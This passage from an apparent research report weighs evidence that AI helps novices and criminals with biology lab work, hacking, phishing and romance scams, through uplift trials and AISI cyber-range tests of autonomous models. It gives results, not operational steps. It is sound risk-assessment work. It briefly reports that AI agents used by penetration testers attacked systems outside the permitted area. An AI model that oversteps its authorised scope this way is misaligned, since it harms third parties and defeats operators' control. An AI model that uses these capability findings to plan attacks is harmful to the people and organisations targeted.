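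Criminal groups in Southeast Asia have staffed online scams by imprisoning workers. In August 2023 the UN human rights office reported that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run scams. Recruiters had lured many of them with false job offers. These figures are estimates because nobody can count the people inside guarded compounds. If 220,000 people each worked ten hours a day, six days a week, they would supply nearly 700 million hours a year.

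Trafficking and guarding people costs money and attracts the police. The gangs would have had little reason to do it if software could have held the conversations, or if they could have hired enough willing workers at a wage they were prepared to pay. Labour was therefore a real constraint on this kind of fraud, but forced labour gave the gangs cheap workers and made the constraint much weaker than it would otherwise have been.

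The compounds provide less evidence that *expertise* was scarce. A gang that can make a kidnapped office worker follow a script doesn't need a master fraudster for each person it defrauds. However, the UN office noted that many captives were well educated, knew how to use computers and spoke several languages. The gangs seem to have wanted skills that are common among graduates but hard to hire for crime. One of those skills, fluent conversation in many languages, is among the things language models do best.

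Gangs wouldn't necessarily free their captive workers if AI reduced the labour that scam conversations require. If AI lets each worker handle five times as many victims, a gang could earn the same with a fifth of its workers, or keep them all and earn more. It would probably keep them all for as long as it could find new victims and launder the money. Experiments are needed to test how well AI can hold these conversations by itself, but the size of the compounds shows how much labour it could replace.

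### The cost of treating each victim differently

Carlini and colleagues also measured the cost of tailoring an attack to each victim after a break-in. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment. A model could instead read a victim's messages and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. The researchers tried this on a public collection of half a million real emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron.

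For simple secrets such as passwords, the extra cost of using a language model was modest. A conventional scanning tool processed all the emails for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords. A language model found more than 600, with fewer false alarms, for $60 to $100. The researchers calculated that the model was worth using if a stolen password was worth more than 40 cents.

Finding material for blackmail cost much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair with a colleague, but running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. A total of $3,000, for example, would be $20 per employee, and most employees would have had nothing to hide. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that such attacks worked but were still too expensive to use widely, though they expected falling prices to change this. If the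 cost fell 100-fold, reading one person's emails would cost 20 cents.

AI has already reduced the expertise needed for simple break-ins. In October 2026 Sanabria described research by the consultancy NorForge on criminals who had given an AI agent instructions as brief as "fetch credit cards". NorForge could observe the criminals because they had forgotten to secure their own systems. The attacks cost $4.17 per target, or about $50 per successful attack. Sanabria points out that the criminals could have paid less by running models on their own computers.

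NorForge's figures cover the attacks' costs but not the criminals' earnings, so they don't prove that the attacks were profitable, though a successful theft of credit cards would probably bring in more than $50. The agent mostly exploited basic security mistakes, so the figures don't apply to well-defended companies. They also don't show whether tailored blackmail is profitable, since these criminals were stealing cards and cryptocurrency.

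The agent failed about 90% of the time, which Sanabria cites to counter the idea that AI can hack anything. That failure rate would ruin a hired hacker who spends weeks on each victim, but at $4.17 per target, a criminal only has to pay for about a dozen attempts to get one success.

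## Trials with novices: laboratory biology

A failed attempt in a biology laboratory may waste a week, and a beginner may not know what went wrong, so quick repetition can't make up for a low success rate as it can in hacking. Researchers have begun to measure how often beginners succeed with AI's help by giving AI to some and withholding it from others. They use harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as making a biological weapon.

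### How an uplift trial works

In a randomised trial, chance decides which beginners get the AI. If they chose for themselves, the AI users might do better because they were keener or had more training. The *control group* gets everything the other group gets except the AI, usually including the open internet. Apart from access to AI, the groups should then differ only by chance, and statistical methods can estimate how much chance might have contributed to the result. Careful researchers also register their main outcome publicly before they start, so they can't later pick whichever result looks best.

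They can report the result as a difference in success rates, or as a *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate in the control group

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference, and 2 means that it doubled the success rate. A 95% *confidence interval* around the ratio gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true ratio. If the interval includes 1, the trial hasn't shown that AI had an effect, but it hasn't shown that there is none either, especially if the interval is wide.

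### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest bench trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. The other 76 had no access to the models.

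The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but they had a fully equipped laboratory, a safety course, 39 four-hour sessions and a stock list that included materials they didn't need. The staff who judged their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

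The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. With AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), and with the internet alone, 5 of 76 (6.6%). The risk ratio is

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters, and also with AI multiplying it by two and a half. If just two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

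The trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect on tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that gap. At the rates they actually found, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) The result is good evidence against the large effect they had planned for, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

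More people succeeded at the individual tasks:

| Task | Internet alone | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

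The AI group did better at four of the five, but every interval includes 1. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are likely to be similar, so each task's result adjusts the estimates for the others. It also allows for some people being better than others at everything. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this type by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

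This second interval is Bayesian, so if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies within it and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

These are the best single estimates available of AI's effect on novices' lab work in 2025. But five tasks give little basis for predicting the effect on a sixth, and the researchers chose this analysis after the main one had produced so few successes. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes a "positive trend" that is not statistically significant, which seems fair. The pooled estimate is more useful for showing that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have tripled novices' success on tasks like these.

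### The cells, and the steps in between

AI's benefit was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group. If AI had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 80% against 63%, and would occur by chance 2.5% of the time. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and its successful members typically needed three attempts instead of four.

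The result could still be luck. With five independent tasks and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test. If the effect is real, it is moderate. AI multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, close to the 1.9 for scoring one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning, which is roughly the difference between an average score and one in the top sixth.

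Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22. The results at different steps are linked, since anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A group that merely starts more tasks will therefore look better at every step. A model designed for ordered steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

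Partial progress matters because the trial stopped after eight weeks, and a real wrongdoer might keep going. Some of the people who had got further by then might have finished with more time. But 13% of each group reached the halfway mark for producing the virus, so AI gave no advantage there.

The word "novice" could mislead here too. Four in five participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. Their average score for non-verbal reasoning was about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. They were new to laboratory work, but probably quicker to learn than most of the millions of people counted in theoretical estimates of who might become capable. They also didn't have to buy anything, set up a laboratory, hide from anyone or connect the separate tasks into one project. Even with these advantages, about 94% of them didn't complete the core tasks.

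### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller trial had already shown how hard such measurements are. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a biology bench. The task took three days and used harmless bacteria. Five participants could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

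On the first attempt, three of the five with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it, a risk ratio of 3. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI group had succeeded. The paper reports three successes for the control group, but the attempts it describes add up to two.

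The staff also helped anyone who got stuck, so neither group's success rate shows what people could do without human help. Romero-Severson and colleagues called the work a pilot and drew no conclusion about the size of the effect. Their observations are more informative than their totals. An earlier version of the test used a model with vision and voice, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The later model did not make this error, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

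They recommend choosing a task that hardly anyone in the control group can complete, because if most people succeed without AI, AI can't raise the success rate much. Hong's trial shows the problem with making the task too hard. A very hard task can reveal a huge effect, but a moderate one is almost impossible to measure without many more participants.

### The same models on screen

Early studies of planning and research on a computer had found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two of them. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 produced at most a slight improvement compared with the internet. In a RAND exercise, language models made no significant difference to how workable people's attack plans were.

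This had changed by mid-2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of test questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

That figure is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large improvement, but most of the answers were still wrong.

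With AI, the novices' score on one set of virology questions rose from 5% to 28%, while experts using the internet scored 22%. On questions about human pathogens, the novices' score rose from 10% to 41%, compared with 31% for experts. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. On the fourth, in molecular biology, the experts scored 33% and the novices 25%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their scores don't show the best an expert could do.

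AI working alone often did better than novices using it. In molecular biology it scored 49%, about twice the score of novices who had access to it. On another set of questions about biology research, it scored 61% and novices using it scored 42%. About 83% of the people with AI tried to check its answers, and people who deferred to it more tended to score higher. Novices seem to have rejected good advice because they weren't qualified to judge it. Ouagrham-Gormley worried that the same inability would lead them to accept bad advice.

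The exceptions are instructive. On a very difficult general exam, novices with AI scored 28%, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues think people add value on open-ended problems, but they also say that a few participants found questions from this exam posted online, which could explain some of the gap. On a long virology task, AI gave no advantage at all. There the researchers had handed every novice the scientific paper behind the task, so much of AI's usual benefit may have come from finding the right information. (An omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected that result.)

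The study has a weaker design than Hong's. Only ten people did all the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the results on those questions depend on the habits of very few people. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program, and each usually did one computing task. But the effect is so large, and appears in so many of the tests, that these weaknesses probably don't account for most of it.

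### Why the bench and the screen disagree

Zhang found a large uplift and Hong didn't, but both gave people models from mid-2025, so a difference between generations of AI can't explain the gap. The type of work explains more of it. A novice can get full marks on a written test by copying the model's answer, whereas in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the model's instructions.

Test questions are also written by experts, who have already noticed the problem, picked out the relevant facts and described them in the right technical terms. A novice at the bench has to do all this before the model can help, and 40% of the AI group in Hong's trial never uploaded a photograph. People who used the models more weren't significantly better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn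 by watching. During the trial, the AI users lost confidence in the models, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The results for the individual tasks don't fit well with the explanation that AI failed because the work required tacit knowledge. Growing cells requires careful handling and the ability to recognize healthy cells, so it should depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher, and AI helped most clearly with this task. Assembling DNA involves more planning on a computer, but the AI group did slightly worse at it than the control group. The models often gave wrong answers about the design and the materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but was no quicker to request the right ones.

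Part of the barrier in Hong's trial was therefore a lack of correct explicit knowledge, which better models can supply. This part has probably shrunk since 2025. Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology systems, released after their trial, that make fewer errors of this kind.

The way the two studies measured success also widened the gap. Zhang's score is an average, so every extra correct answer raises it. Hong's main outcome required success at all three core tasks. Only 16% of the AI group completed the hardest one, assembling the DNA, so no more than 16% could have completed all three, however much AI helped with the cells. If a future model removed that obstacle, the completion rate could rise suddenly after years in which AI had seemed not to help.

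### Do people with some training matter more?

One objection to all these trials is that they test the wrong people. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that helping experts matters more than helping novices, and that AI will help experts first. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a reason to expect this. People with some university training in biology can ask more precise questions and judge the replies, and specialists in a neighbouring field can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

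Hong's trial provides little evidence on whether people with more biology experience gain more from AI. The more experienced participants didn't gain significantly more, but nearly all participants had very little experience, so the trial couldn't show what happens at higher levels of training.

Anthropic has tested more qualified people, but only on written plans, not laboratory work. In its earlier trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some of them had access to a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

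In April 2026 Anthropic described two further trials in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model). In one, people with doctorates in biology used the model to try to plan a catastrophic biological attack. None of them produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model on its own, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies abilities people already have. This partly supports the objection, since it implies that the model helps skilled people most. But even with the model's help, the participants with doctorates did not match the experts.

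In the other trial, participants wrote a laboratory protocol for making a difficult virus. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary of the card, those using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 11.6 for those with only the internet and 6.5 for those using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A second summary, *Section 2*, gives 6.6 for the earlier model and adds that nobody produced a complete protocol.

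A large fall in errors can leave the success rate near zero. If critical failures occurred at random, about 1 protocol in 74 would have none at an average of 4.3 per protocol, compared with more than a third at an average of 1. The people in this trial may therefore have been much closer to success than their lack of complete protocols suggests, although even with a faultless protocol they would have had to do the lab work.

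Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median was 2, which stands for saving an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. These ratings are opinions and don't measure the model's actual effect. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, the company again concluded that AI couldn't replace the very specialised expertise needed for a new type of weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, finds that this conclusion depends mostly on tests run by people, in which the models lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas.

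Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, so its results can't be compared with those of Hong or Zhang. A laboratory trial of experts would settle more questions, but one of the researchers on Hong's trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), expects it to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

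The trial would also need to measure a different outcome. A specialist who already succeeds 60% of the time can't improve by a factor of more than 1.67, so a success ratio would make AI look unhelpful even if it halved the time she needed. For a group in hiding, that time could matter more than the success rate. The novice trials are evidence about how many new people could become dangerous, but they don't measure how much faster existing experts have become.

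### What forecasters expected, and what has changed since

Hong's result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
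| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work once was. The former Soviet scientist made the same mistake in telling Ouagrham-Gormley that making an anthrax weapon was easy. But there were only 17 virologists, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

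The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would succeed with AI. They predicted 27%, but a 95% interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%. It is less certain that they were wrong about how much AI would multiply the completion rate. They expected a factor of 2.25, and the trial's interval extends to 2.62.

Learning the result changed their view of the danger only a little. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in success rates would roughly double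 the risk, which is reasonable if a lack of motive and other obstacles also limit such attacks.

They expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. As of December 2026, no bench trial with a 2026 model appears to be public, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, published in September, discusses none. The two newest models in Hong's trial came out in August 2025 and reached participants only in the trial's final weeks. The best bench evidence is therefore more than a year old, and models have improved very quickly since then.

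New models come out faster than trials can be completed. The METR post says this trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, during which developers released four leading models. It proposes a new trial every six months and argues that the main obstacle is finding people who can run one, since adding another model to an existing trial costs little. It also warns that trials may underestimate AI, because participants may not yet know how to use it most effectively. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was supporting longer studies of laboratory skill and tacit knowledge.

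## Trials with novices: hacking and fraud

### The RAND trial

A beginner can attempt a complete hacking attack in a day on a practice system, without harming anyone. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of such attempts, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and had 157 participants, from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half could use leading AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest worked without AI.

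The participants had eight hours for three "attack chains", each a series of linked tasks that make up a whole attack. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains in completion rates weren't statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and the technical participants' by 5.

The 18-point gain among novices is uncertain because they were only part of a fairly small trial. Suppose that 40% of 30 novices with AI finished, compared with 22% of 30 without it (all invented numbers). The 95% confidence interval for the gain would then run from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 41. The difference between the gains of novices and technical participants is even less certain, because it combines the errors in two estimates. Technical participants may also have had less room to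 improve on an easy task.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Neither gain was statistically significant, and both are hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who failed. If AI helped some slower participants finish challenges they would otherwise have given up on, their times would lower the AI group's average speed and hide part of the benefit.

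The low completion rates are already a poor guide to what a novice can do. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, June 2026) reported that newer AI agents had solved all of the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with almost no hacking knowledge from the person using them. The trial's findings about where in an attack the advice helped are still useful.

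### Starting and finishing

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve performance on all the tasks. The difference matters because

people who succeed = people who get started × share of starters who finish

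and help with either part increases the total. Suppose 10,000 people want to try an attack. Without AI, 20% get past the first stage and a tenth of those finish, which makes 200 successful attackers. With AI, 60% get past the first stage. The 4,000 extra starters are less able, so only 5% of them finish, but that still adds another 200. The number of successful attackers has doubled, although AI gave nobody any help after the first stage.

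These numbers are invented, but a trial the size of RAND's would probably miss such an effect. With completion rates of 2% without AI and 4% with it, a group of 78 people would contain one or two finishers without AI and about three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from luck. A trial also recruits people and gives them a task, so it can't measure how many people would try an attack only if they had AI.

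If AI draws more people into attempting attacks but the newcomers all give up at the second obstacle, the extra attempts do little damage. The harm depends largely on whether beginners learn enough from AI to get further next time.

Some evidence comes from "capture the flag" hacking competitions, in which players break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that the most common strategy was to hand the whole challenge to an AI agent. On harder challenges, players with little expertise followed the agent into dead ends or kept asking for new answers, hoping one would work. Beginners who asked it for explanations and persisted were able to learn from it. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) describes a case where an AI assistant didn't solve a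 player's problem but identified the type of problem, which was enough to keep the player working on it.

Both accounts fit RAND's finding that AI helps people start, as do the competition results in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. About 73% of teams with AI solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of teams without it. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high across all participants but only 1.69 times among the top 5%, and the best human team solved more challenges than the best AI team. However, AI use was not randomly assigned, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways.

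### Practised testers

People who already have some skill may get more help with finishing. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience in penetration testing, attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. They paired people of similar experience and randomly chose one of each pair to use an AI coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a practice network with an outer zone facing the internet and protected internal networks behind it.

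All 40 testers got into the outer zone. Thirteen of the 20 testers with AI (65%) went on to break into an internal system, compared with three of the 20 without it (15%). If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time. But a tester without AI got the highest overall score.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same agent alone for eight hours. It found 22 weaknesses, more than the average of 15.3 for testers who used it, but never reached an internal system. Human judgement seems to have made the difference. When one tester's agent reported that it was out of options, the tester told it to keep looking, and it later succeeded. Another tester accepted a similar report and stopped. However, the agent ran alone only once and might have done better on a second attempt.

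These testers gained much more than the technical participants in RAND's trial, but the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute this to the testers' experience. Yu's testers had a newer model that could carry out the work itself. It was also harder to control. Fifteen of the 20 testers with AI attacked systems outside the permitted area, compared with two of those without it. A criminal wouldn't care about permission, but attacking the wrong systems could alert a defender.

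### Targeted phishing

Experiments on deception usually treat the participants as targets and compare how well an AI and a skilled person deceive them. The results indicate whether AI can replace the expert, but not how well a novice would do with the same AI, so these experiments don't measure uplift.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent phishing emails to 101 people recruited mainly around universities. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to its target. An AI tool looked up each person online and wrote a tailored email. Of those who received a fully automated email, 54% clicked the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and 12% for ordinary phishing emails. In the previous year's studies, AI had needed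 human help to match experts.

The experts and the AI scored equally, but with only about 25 people in each group, their true scores could still differ by about 27 points in either direction. The comparison was also uneven, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group while the AI wrote a different one for each person. *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) covers the same four types of email and 101 participants, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

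A university ethics board reviewed the experiment beforehand. The participants knew they would receive targeted marketing emails, but not that the emails would be phishing or that the researchers would record clicks. Heiding and colleagues told them afterwards.

A much larger experiment had less impressive results for AI. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 employees of a German university in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They compared emails personalised by AI with generic ones, and with 100 that a senior researcher personalised by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

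| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Generic, written by people | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |

(Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0%, which is the share of emails sent.)

They conclude that personalisation by AI nearly tripled the click rate. That overstates its effect, because everyone who got a personalised email had public information online, but most people who got a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information online, and about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation by AI less than doubled the click rate. It hardly helped with the people who had the most information online, apparently because the AI made less direct use of the details it had found.

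The human's emails drew clicks more than twice as often as the AI's, but the AI's were far cheaper. Each AI email cost about three cents, or roughly 30 cents per click. At a hypothetical $60 an hour for the researcher's time, each handmade email would have cost $7, or about $29 per click. On Herley's account of crime as a business, such a large drop in cost can matter more than a lower success rate.

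Several differences could explain why 54% clicked in one study and 10% in the other. Heiding's participants had just volunteered, had told the researchers their field of work and were expecting emails. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming. Czybik and colleagues also used fairly small models that they could run on their own computers, so a stronger model would probably have done better. The human benchmark is weak in both experiments because it rests on a single email in one and a single writer in the other.

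The university's staff couldn't opt out, because the experiment was part of compulsory security training. The administration, the staff council and data protection officers approved it. The researchers read every personalised email before sending it and removed four. They analysed clicks only for whole groups. Anyone who clicked saw a page of advice on recognising phishing.

### A week of conversation

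Unlike a phishing email, which has to work only once, a romance scam depends on weeks of conversation. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could build the trust such a scam relies on. Their 22 participants each texted two strangers for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The participants thought both strangers were people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each stranger asked the participant to install a harmless app.

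The participants gave the AI a higher overall trust score than the human partner, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. They also sent the AI at least 70% of their messages. About 46% (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI suggested, compared with 18% (four people) for the human partner's app. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, but 18% of the time if none of them did. The two partners also recommended different apps for different reasons, so some people may have preferred one of the apps.

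The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal work. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that a scammer with months of practice would probably have done better. The participants had also agreed to keep talking, whereas a real target can ignore the first message. Another ten people had enrolled but dropped out, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study.

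An ethics board approved the deception because telling people about the AI would have defeated the study's purpose. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, kept the conversations platonic and banned links and calls. Staff reviewed the messages twice a day and could stop a conversation. Afterwards the researchers revealed which partner was the AI and let people delete their data. One participant wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers reported no harm, but the safeguards couldn't remove all the discomfort.

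### Why fraud looks easier for AI

In RAND's hacking trial, as in Hong's laboratory trial, a person had to understand the AI's advice and act on it. In the fraud experiments, the AI deceived people directly with its own words, so nobody's inexperience limited it. This difference probably explains much of why AI did so well at deception while novices with AI were failing at hacking. It also suggests that the gap will shrink as AI agents learn to carry out attacks themselves, and the repeat of RAND's challenges supports this.

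The fraud experiments still needed expertise, but at the stage of building the tools. Researchers made the phishing tools and the chat agent, which a novice with an ordinary chatbot might not be able to do. However, a few skilled builders could supply many unskilled users.

None of these experiments included a completed fraud. Clicking a link doesn't give away a password, and installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. The interviewees said that low-level workers built up the victim's trust, then handed over to senior specialists who took the money. AI may therefore be able to do the most labour-intensive part of the fraud before it can do the most skilled part. Using AI even for the labour-intensive part may not be worth the money yet, since the interviewees said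 trafficked workers were still cheaper.

### Volunteers and criminals

As in Hong's trial, the volunteers had to stop when their time ran out. A criminal can keep going or look for an easier victim, so short trials probably underestimate what he could achieve. Relatedly, Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for attackers whom AI has made more persistent.

Other differences have the opposite effect, making the trials overstate how much AI helps criminals. The practice systems in RAND's challenges had no defenders watching for intruders, and volunteers don't risk prison if somebody notices them. Criminals can also buy ready-made tools or hire help, as the Uber hackers did. AI adds less for someone with those options than for a volunteer whose only alternative is to work alone.

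Potential victims also change their behaviour, which a short experiment can miss. At the German university, 5.3% and 7.0% of staff clicked in two exercises with generic emails in 2024, and 4.1% clicked on a similar email in the later experiment. Czybik and colleagues think the training may have worked, though more staff may also have been on holiday. Most of those staff had probably seen few AI-personalised emails before, so the 10% click rate for those emails may not reliably predict how people will respond once they are common.

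## Tests of AI systems working alone

In a trial with novices, the AI's knowledge has an effect only if a novice acts on it. Suppose a model's advice is right 80% of the time and a novice carries out correct advice successfully 10% of the time (both numbers are invented). The novice then succeeds 8% of the time. If the model, with the same knowledge, can do the work itself and the novice only has to state the goal, the novice succeeds about 80% of the time.

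Such a trial can therefore show little uplift until the AI can do the task without the person. The earlier trials contain signs of this. On several of Zhang's biology tests, models alone outscored the novices using them, and newer agents solved every RAND hacking challenge in under an hour. Researchers also have to test the AI by itself to find out what an unskilled user could obtain.

### A network with no planted way in

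The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack on their own using *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to AISI, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

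AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It has stronger security controls than the institute's earlier ranges and, unlike them, has no weak path planted for the models to find. AISI wanted to see whether a model could find and use a way in by itself, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models did so in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the figures in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

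| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive wrote that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The instructions matter most for the expertise barrier because anyone could have written them. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that the models received only a broad goal, to compromise the company's network. The models formed their own hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

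The conditions also favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and the network was smaller than a typical company's. The test therefore can't show whether the models could avoid detection or do damage in a real company. A setup error also gave the models more access to the inside of the network than AISI had intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The error makes their success less impressive, but it matters less for the comparison between models, as long as all three had the same access.

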